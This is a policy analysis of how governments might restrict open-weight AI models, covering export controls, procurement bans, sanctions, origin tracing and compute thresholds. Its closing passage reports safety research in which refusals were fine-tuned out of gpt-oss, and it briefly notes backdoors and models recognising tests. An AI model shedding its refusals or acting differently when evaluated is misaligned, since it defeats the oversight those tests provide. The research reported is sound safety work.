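A government can forbid its staff to use a model and refuse to buy products that contain it. In February 2025, Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices around the same time.

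Bans on using a model on government devices are probably the easiest limit on users to enforce. Agencies' own IT departments check compliance, and they can enforce a ban well because they control which software the machines can install and which sites staff can reach. Leaked weights don't defeat such a ban, because it isn't meant to keep the model from anyone outside government. However, it protects only the government's own systems.

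Drafters of a ban have to decide whether it covers the service, the weights or both. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to the company's servers in China. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, though an attacker could still hijack an agent built on those weights. A ban on the app alone would not cover an American product that contains DeepSeek's weights.

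Buyers may not notice such weights in a product, so a procurement rule should require sellers to disclose which model the product is built on and report any change. The government would mostly rely on the seller's word, so it would need penalties for false declarations and a right to inspect.

Procurement rules can also affect private customers. A contractor that sells the same software to the government and to businesses may drop a Chinese model for all customers to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions.

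### Liability for companies that host a model

Also in 2025, the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios reports that officials abandoned the idea.

Liability leaves the checking to the host, which could screen its customers, raise its prices to cover the risk or stop offering the model. Having to give a "guarantee" would probably lead many hosts to stop, because no known test can prove that a model as large as K3 is free of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that a secret trigger sets off. A host could more easily meet a narrower duty to run specified tests, keep the model away from other customers' data and save logs, with liability only if it failed to do so.

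The order would also have needed to define hosting. A company that sells answers from K3 is clearly a host, but a cloud company that rents out servers may not know that a customer has installed K3 on them. If the rule covered both, cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers run. If it covered only companies that sell answers, a customer who lost access could rent a server and install the same weights.

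Customers can also go abroad. Dean Ball of OpenAI has warned that scaring the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers", as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. If so, the rule would move users to less secure hosts, which is the opposite of its purpose.

### What became of the US options

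In July 2026, Axios described four options that the administration had considered the year before. Two of them, the advisory and the order on hosts, would limit users. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions.

| Option in 2025 | Who considered it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on Chinese laboratories | National Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director | Discourage companies from using the models |
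| Order on hosts | White House | Allow hosting only with a security guarantee and liability |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | Use existing supply-chain powers against Chinese open models |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Cut off US access to the laboratories without a licence |

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all four in 2025. K3 led to their revival in July 2026, after some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. A source familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that "what's actually happening is slower and more durable" than a ban, and listed procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Another source described a plan to draw attention to possible backdoors while encouraging American open models.

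The administration then backed away from sanctions and trade bans, and its August framework did not restrict published open models. Axios at that point treated the four options from 2025 as tools the government could still use against Chinese models, rather than rules in force, and called the question "far from resolved". Beijing took the next formal step in October, when it proposed its own export controls.

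### Whether official pressure amounts to a ban

Critics object that warnings and procurement pressure can produce a ban that no legislature has voted for. Ball predicted, "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." A bank that hears often enough about backdoors will drop Chinese models without being ordered to. The public then has no rule to comment on, and officials never have to show that the models are as dangerous as they implied. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

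Defenders of such measures can reply that a government may choose what it buys and ought to tell companies about flaws it finds. A startup can still download K3 after a warning. Ball, who works for one of the closed laboratories, also described a "happy middle ground" in which the big cloud companies keep serving Chinese models.

Whether official pressure amounts to a ban depends on the user. A bank effectively loses a model if its regulator disapproves of it, but a hobbyist can still run a small model on a laptop. A business that needs a model as large as K3 faces a de facto ban if official pressure leads the main hosts to stop offering it.

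An agency can avoid this by explaining both what is wrong with the model and how to use it acceptably. It might tell companies to run a hijacking test, keep the model on an isolated machine and give it no access to customer records. A company that has done this can show its regulator the results. If the agency only hints at backdoors, a cautious company can satisfy it only by avoiding the model.

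### The June 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government applied the strictest control, an export rule that excludes foreigners, to two closed models. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The reason was the models' hacking ability, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living in the US, including some Anthropic employees.

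The government's order applied only to foreigners, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. But Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans. It restored service nineteen days later, on July 1, after the government lifted the order.

Nationality is hard to check because companies rarely need to know it. A typical account has an email address, a payment card and an IP address that suggests a country. A German engineer in California would look American on all three. Business accounts are even harder to check, since one contract may cover thousands of employees, or an app whose users never deal with the model's developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and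 their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An employer that gives its staff access to a model might then have to separate them by nationality.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. Chinese companies benefited from the publicity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order. The company said on social media that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

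The order may push more customers towards Chinese open models, as analysts expected, but those models were already popular. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week that ended with the order all came from Chinese companies, and it was too early for the order to have had much effect. Price was a strong attraction. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

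### Applying the same rule to open weights

Suppose the Commerce Department sent the same letter to Amazon about its open-weight model Ergo. If the letter arrived before release, Amazon could not put the weights on a public repository without a licence, because people in any country could download them. Amazon could ask for a licence that covered everyone, or give the weights only to verified Americans and hope that none of the thousands of recipients shared them. If the government refused the licence, the rule against foreign access would in practice forbid open release.

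If the letter arrived after release, Amazon would have nothing to switch off, and foreigners who had the weights would keep them. US export rules also generally exempt technology that is already public.

Anthropic had customer accounts, billing records and sole possession of its models, but it still could not distinguish Americans from foreigners at short notice. An open-weight developer knows far less about its users and would find this harder. With several months' warning, though, Anthropic might have built an identity check like the ones banks use and kept its American customers. The episode provides no evidence about leaks, because Anthropic's customers never had a model file to pass on.

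Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse at home. The second point is hard to answer, because a rule that excludes only foreigners would still allow an American criminal to use the model.

The Lawfare article draws a similar lesson from US chip controls. It accepts that a model as capable as Mythos could give an attacker real advantages if its guardrails failed, but notes that China narrowed the gap in AI during three years of tightening restrictions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), however, credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. Even if that is right, it doesn't support controlling published weights, because a smuggler has to move each chip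 physically, while one person with a copy of the weights can supply a whole country.

### China's draft export controls

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to an article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that by August officials were converging on a tiered system that would keep the most sensitive models in China.

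Webster gives several reasons why Beijing had not yet stopped any open release. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users. Officials probably feel secure about users at home, because they pass through several layers of identity checks to get online and would need millions of dollars of hardware to run the best models at full capacity. Beijing can also expect new dangers to appear in American models first. Webster thinks a serious risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could still change officials' minds.

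On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The table combines details from Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

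| Treatment in the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Large models trained on China's "core data"; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; generation of malicious code |
| Export restricted | Large models of any size trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Outside the controls | Access through a programming interface, app or website; lightweight models on personal devices; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

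The catalogue also sets thresholds for large models. Stan takes these from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, has more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks in the world's top ten for capability. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a new model of its size would qualify.

The draft's controls depend on whether a company moves listed technology out of China, for example by selling it to a foreign organisation or licensing it for use abroad, not on the user's nationality. A German manufacturer could therefore come under the controls if it wanted to install a restricted model on its own servers, but would not if it used the same model through a Chinese company's website. A Chinese company that ran the model on its own cloud abroad could qualify for easier treatment.

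These rules would encourage foreign businesses to rent Chinese models instead of keeping their own copies. AsiaOne points out that Chinese companies could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. The businesses would then depend on a foreign company and its government for access, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

The commerce ministry said that exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for lighter measures such as automatic licensing. Once a model is public, the draft's exclusion for open-source releases appears to remove it from the controls, regardless of who downloads it or passes it on. For open weights, the draft is therefore in practice a check on the developer before release, though its stated subject is transfers abroad.

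The exclusion for public technology appears to exempt Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because the model was already available for download when the ministries proposed to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering flaws.

Public comments on the draft closed on November 15, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Companies have still had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16, including exports already under way. Six days after the draft came out, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to a Reuters request for comment.

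CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The commerce ministry insists that the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. Events so far fit the ministry's account better. If Yuyuan Tantian is right, two leading developers completed registration in under a week. Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the registration rule was in force. As Webster observes, the Chinese government could already stop a domestic company from releasing a model. Registration would give it advance notice of listed exports and more time to decide whether to use that power.

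## Limiting who may make or contribute to a model

A rule about contributors can target the laboratory that releases a model, the people who supply code, data or altered versions, or a country's own citizens who work with a foreign laboratory. A government can mostly influence a foreign laboratory only by restricting what the laboratory buys, but it can punish its own citizens for helping. Such rules are hardest to enforce against volunteers known only by a username.

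The US debate has centred on the Entity List, financial sanctions, supply-chain rules, origin labels and limits on joint research. Most of these tools restrict dealings with a company, not the model files it has already released publicly.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2025). Anyone who wants to send a listed company the goods, software or technology named in its entry needs a licence. Some entries cover everything subject to US export rules. Officials usually review licence applications with a presumption that they will refuse them.

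The restriction applies to what the company receives. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, say that the bureau has no jurisdiction over imports and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the company, although BIS advises caution in dealing with it. After the Chinese equipment maker Huawei was listed in 2019, BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020) said that Americans could still import Huawei phones and pay Huawei for them. They needed a licence to send a phone back for repair.

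The same applies to published weights. Commerce listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but the listing does not stop an American from downloading Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because the downloader receives a file and sends nothing controlled in return. Hugging Face still used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack on its systems. BIS's guidance indicates that a listing does not cut off US access to weights that are already public, although Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* says a listing would effectively cut off US access without a licence.

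The listing matters when an American sends something to the laboratory. An engineer who privately gives Z.ai an unpublished improvement to its training code may need a licence, even if they talk in California. Export rules generally no longer apply if the engineer posts the improvement publicly. A company may pay to use Z.ai's online service, but should check whether it would be exporting unpublished technical data in its prompts.

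Zhipu said at the time that the listing would not substantially affect its business, TechCentral reported. Earlier chip controls had already limited the company's access to the best hardware. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3, so the listing did not stop it from making strong models, though Zhipu might have made better ones with American suppliers.

Drafters also need to name the right companies, because under BIS's guidance a listing does not automatically cover legally separate subsidiaries. That guidance came just after Commerce suspended for one year a rule that would have extended listings to majority-owned affiliates. The suspension is due to end in November 2026, so anyone relying on the guidance should check whether the suspension still applies.

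### The DeepSeek listing that Washington held back

In 2025 the interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off on listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a June 2026 Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to try to get restricted chips. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, connects the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

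The delay shows that the power to list companies is also a bargaining chip in trade talks, which makes it an unreliable safety measure. Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but its published models would have been as easy to download as before.

By mid-October 2026 Commerce had listed no Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November it listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Commerce did not claim in the rule that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities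 to Export Blacklist* (2026), but it was not listed because of Alibaba's models.

Commerce also issued a rule that month to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, as the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes. Without such a rule, a laboratory that cannot buy the chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. The rule restricts access to chips before a model is trained, when there are no weights to copy, so it may constrain future Chinese models more than a listing would. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

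### How much distillation explains

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, or training their own models on Claude's outputs. It said they had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts for about 16 million exchanges. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. Axios reported that Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as part of open innovation and condemned only the "large-scale, covert" kind. The Treasury Secretary threatened both sanctions and Entity List designations.

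In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

Account records can show that a laboratory collected a closed model's answers, but not how much those answers improved its own model. Measuring that would require training K3 again without the answers and comparing the two versions, and only Moonshot has the data to do so. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. His caution, like Dean Ball's doubts about K3, deserves some weight, since OpenAI would benefit if customers believed its rivals' models were copies.

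It is also unclear from the dates whether Moonshot copied from Fable 5. The model was offline for 19 of the 34 days before K3's release, so Moonshot had little time to copy from it in that period. Moonshot could still have collected answers before the shutdown, or from other Claude models.

Better evidence may come from Anthropic's new defences. Zhou reports that by October the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%. If Chinese laboratories depended heavily on that reasoning, their next models should fall further behind. The new chip rule could have the same effect, which will make the effect of the defences harder to isolate.

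The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in a commentary that distillation is not always theft and should be judged by how the developer obtained and used the outputs. It recommends enforcing laws against credential fraud and trade secret theft, and restricting access to chips, instead of banning a class of models. This would target the misconduct more precisely than a rule based on a model's country of origin, which would also cover Chinese laboratories that had copied nothing. But US courts may have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company in Beijing, so the closed model developer's own defences will probably matter more.

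### Financial sanctions and supply-chain rules

The Treasury Department keeps a separate list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans generally may not provide goods or services to anyone on the list or receive them from anyone on it, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. The same rules apply to companies at least half owned by listed parties.

If Treasury put Moonshot on this list, large American hosts could no longer sign the separate agreement that K3's licence requires, so they would have to drop the model or break the licence. Hugging Face would have to consider closing Moonshot's account. A startup that had already downloaded K3 would not be paying Moonshot, but it would still be relying on Moonshot's free licence. Treasury should say in the order whether that counts as doing business with Moonshot, since a cautious company would otherwise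 assume that it does.

Under a 2019 executive order on supply chains, the US Commerce Department can block transactions in information technology that companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction have designed, developed or supplied, if it finds an unacceptable risk. Transactions include installing and using a product, so the order could in principle cover weights that someone downloads for free.

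Commerce has used this power narrowly. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or providing updates in the United States, but people could legally keep using the software. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese software in internet-connected cars. That rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result.

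If a rule on AI models copied that exemption, an American company could use Qwen as published, but not a private version it had fine-tuned to be safer. The exemption also depends on human-readable source code, which weights are not. A drafter who wants to spare open models would have to write a new exemption.

### Linux and its Russian maintainers

Sanctions have already changed who may help run a large open-source project. Thousands of people contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers worldwide. Maintainers review changes to parts of the kernel, and a public file lists their names. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen maintainers from the file, nearly all with Russian email addresses. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the maintainers could return if they provided sufficient documentation.

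After several days of argument, the kernel developer James Bottomley apologised for how the project had handled the matter and summarised its legal advice, which was based on Treasury sanctions. Anyone whose employer was on the SDN list, subject to a sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company could not be a maintainer. The first announcement had not explained that the rule was about employers, which left people to guess that it was about nationality. Huawei engineers remained maintainers because Huawei was on the Entity List, not the SDN list.

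Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the removals. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate Linux community. The removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel, which Russians could still download. Bottomley hoped the removals would satisfy Treasury, so that the project would not also have to remove existing patches. Nothing suggests that the kernel became safer, though that was not the purpose of the sanctions.

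A repository could apply the same test to people who upload models. It could close the accounts of those who work for a sanctioned company, and publish the criterion beforehand to avoid the confusion that Linux caused. Other people could still upload copies of the same files.

Training data is harder to remove from a model than code is from Linux. Linux developers can read a suspicious patch and remove it, but training spreads each document's influence across billions of weights. A developer who later distrusts a data supplier may have to train the model again, so a rule on data suppliers has to apply before training.

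### Citizens who work with foreign laboratories

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. The bill would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also forbid Americans to invest in Chinese AI or to do AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions. Its penalties, taken from export-control law, go up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Congress has not passed the bill.

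The import ban in Hawley's bill could cover downloading DeepSeek's weights from a Chinese server, which the Entity List does not restrict. The bill's research ban would also go further than current law. BIS allows an American company to collaborate with a listed university on fundamental research if the partners are free to publish the results. Under the bill, the collaboration itself could be an offence even if the resulting paper were public.

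Supporters of such a ban can argue that collaboration passes on know-how that never appears in a paper. American data-labelling companies also sell training data to Chinese laboratories. Bot Mutiny reports that the House report on Chinese models cites a Forbes estimate that they earn about $500 million a year from these sales. The sales involve contracts and invoices, so a ban on them would be fairly easy to enforce.

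A ban on research collaboration would be harder to apply fairly. Universities could check joint grants and appointments, but an American who fixes a bug in Qwen's public code might not know whether that counts as collaboration. Losing one volunteer would do little harm to Qwen's developer, but American researchers would lose a way to learn how Chinese models work. A narrower bill could cover paid work and unpublished technical help and exempt public contributions.

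### When a derivative stops being Chinese

Any rule based on a model's origin has to specify how it treats derivatives of that model. Cheung and Wang report that Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025.

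In a hypothetical example, Alibaba publishes a Qwen model under a free licence. A German company fine-tunes it on legal texts and publishes the result under its own name. An American insurer then fine-tunes the German model to sort claims. The table shows how each rule would apply to the two fine-tuned models if it targeted Alibaba and its technology. One of the rules is section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence authorisation bill for 2027, which would bar the Defense Department from using models by Alibaba and other named Chinese companies.

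| Rule | German model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Not covered | Not covered |
| Financial sanctions | Not covered, unless Alibaba has a financial interest | Same |
| Supply-chain rule | Covered if the rule includes components | Same |
| Hawley's bill | Import probably banned | Probably affected, through the imported German model |
| Senate bill, section 1651 | Chinese | Chinese |
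| Label based on the last major change | German | American |
| Label based on the original weights | Chinese | Chinese |

The Entity List restricts exports to Alibaba, so it does not make the model itself Chinese. Under financial sanctions, the connection to Alibaba would normally end with the German company, unless the licence gave Alibaba a share of revenue. The insurer might then owe money to a sanctioned company two steps away. Alibaba has sought such a share from outside hosts of its largest Qwen 3.8 models.

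Section 1651 sets no number of modifications after which a derivative counts as American. According to Zhou, it covers models whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A model fine-tuned from Qwen three or ten times would still be derived from Qwen. This rule makes sense as protection against a hidden flaw, which fine-tuning may not remove, but less sense as protection against dependence on Alibaba, because the insurer has its own copy of the model.

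The word "substantially" will cause disputes. Fine-tuning can change every weight by a tiny amount, so the insurer could truthfully say that 100% of the numbers are new. A better definition would depend on whether training started from Qwen's weights. Merging models would rarely get around this definition, because averaging weights generally works only for models with the same structure, and usually the same ancestor.

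Distillation stretches the definition furthest, because an American model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers could count as Chinese without containing any of Qwen's weights. By the same logic, K3 would be partly American if Kratsios is right about how Moonshot trained it. A drafter worried about hidden flaws might still want distilled models tested, but should treat them separately from models that contain the original weights.

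Origin labels are a lighter measure. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees recommended a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A label naming Alibaba, the German company and the insurer in order would let customers decide which link matters to them, whereas one reading only "American" would hide the insurer's reliance on Qwen.

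### How an inspector would trace a model

The inspector would start with the insurer's records and the German model's page on Hugging Face, where developers can name the model they started from but don't have to. Spending records would not help much. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models but told the House committees that they had paid none of the developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

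Next, the inspector could check the model's files to see whether the number and size of its layers, and the vocabulary it uses to divide text, match Qwen's. A match would suggest, but not prove, that the model was built from Qwen. In 2023, for example, developers noticed that a model from the Chinese company 01.AI had the same structure as Meta's Llama, but 01.AI said it had trained the weights from scratch.

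Comparing the models' weights gives much stronger evidence. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have weights that barely correlate. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it came from. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, but an inspector can look for the rearrangement and reverse it. Heavy retraining would make the result less certain. To show that the insurer's model came through the German company, and not directly from Qwen, an inspector would need to compare all three sets of weights.

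This works only if the inspector has access to the weights. The insurer keeps its version private, so the rule would need to give inspectors a right to examine it, perhaps on the insurer's own machines. Outsiders occasionally discover a model's origin without that right, but an enforcement system cannot depend on them doing so. According to the House report, Anysphere's reliance on a Moonshot model for Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, became public only after an independent developer identified it.

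To identify a distilled copy, the inspector would need training records, or account logs from the company whose model the developer had copied. Similar answers from the two models would be weak evidence, because many models are trained on the same web pages, including pages that contain other models' output.

No agency could examine 100,000 derivatives this way, but one could ask companies that sell models for sensitive uses to make the same declarations as government suppliers, and could inspect a sample. Companies would also need time to replace a model that failed. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though the company could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

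## Setting a capability threshold

A capability threshold applies to a model based on what it can do, regardless of who made it. A German company that fine-tunes Qwen faces the same limit as Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Drafters have to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, who runs the tests and what a developer must do when a model exceeds it.

### Counting training operations

The easiest thing to measure is how much computation went into training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first compute threshold. The order, which President Trump later revoked, set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP and a lower one at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act, which followed in June 2024, has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

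A compute threshold appeals to lawmakers because developers know how much compute they will use before anyone can test the model's abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act's recitals expect developers to know before training ends that they will exceed the threshold, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

C = 6ND

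C is the number of operations, N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counted operations this way. It left out a step called attention because that typically used less than 10% of the total.

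Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so N must count only the active weights, as in *UberWeb* (2026). The table applies the formula to four models, with inputs from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), *UberWeb* for Qwen3-8B, and Moonshot AI for K3's active weights. K3 has two rows because its total depends on how many tokens Moonshot used.

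| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times over |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | Under |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Under |
| Kimi K3 (2026), if it used as many tokens as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3% under |
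| Kimi K3 (2026), if it used as many tokens as Qwen3-8B | 104 billion | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | More than twice over |

The Llama estimate matches Meta's published figure. The K2 estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed the main training run, but that stage would have needed more than twice the main run's computation to bring the total to 10^25.

K2 is nevertheless the more capable model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with the leading open models of the day. The comparison included K2, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking, but no version of Llama. The EU's threshold therefore covers the older, weaker Llama model but not K2.

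K3 crosses the threshold if Moonshot trained it on about 16 trillion tokens or more. If Moonshot used slightly fewer, whether K3 crosses could depend on the attention step, which the formula ignores. Yet K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another.

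If a drafter wrote "parameters" instead of "active parameters", the results would be very different. K2 has a trillion parameters in total, which would put it at 9.3 × 10^25, well above Llama.

Better training methods also weaken a compute threshold. Moonshot AI says that K3's design and training gave about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2's. If so, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 4 × 10^24 within a year to catch the same ability. Chip controls encourage these efficiency gains. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Zhang said this had pushed the company towards research and efficiency.

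Lowering the threshold would also cover models that nobody is worried about. K2 took only 1.7 times as much computation to train as Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Even if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Compute is still useful for deciding who has to run further tests, because it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it is a poor basis for forbidding a release.

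### Measuring what a model can do

In a direct test, evaluators give the model a dangerous task or, more often, a harmless one that needs the same skill. Under OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. This definition describes the harm well, but someone still has to decide which tests represent that harm and what result counts as reaching the threshold.

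NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warned that restrictions tied to specific benchmarks might not address some important risks. For example, *Beyond the Binary* compares a National Academies report on specialised biological design tools with a RAND report on general language models. The first found that the tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while the second warned that language models were quickly approaching expert performance. A test written for one kind of model would be of little use for assessing the other. Attackers could also use specialised models differently from language models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a specialised model on public biological data to design viruses, or uses it to rank candidates by predicted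 virulence.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once most models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish between them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one OpenAI test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of the estimated human expert score. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation.

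An attacker can also modify an open-weight model after the developer has tested it. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and improved its performance in biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A regulator who tested only the released version would have recorded no ability. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the greatest capability a well-resourced attacker could get from its weights. The developer of a closed model can reasonably test it as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place.

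### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, a process Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model of that quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best methods.

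The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with slight adjustments to the training, it kept its scores on general benchmarks. This confirmed that a competent attacker could remove the refusals without making the model much less useful.

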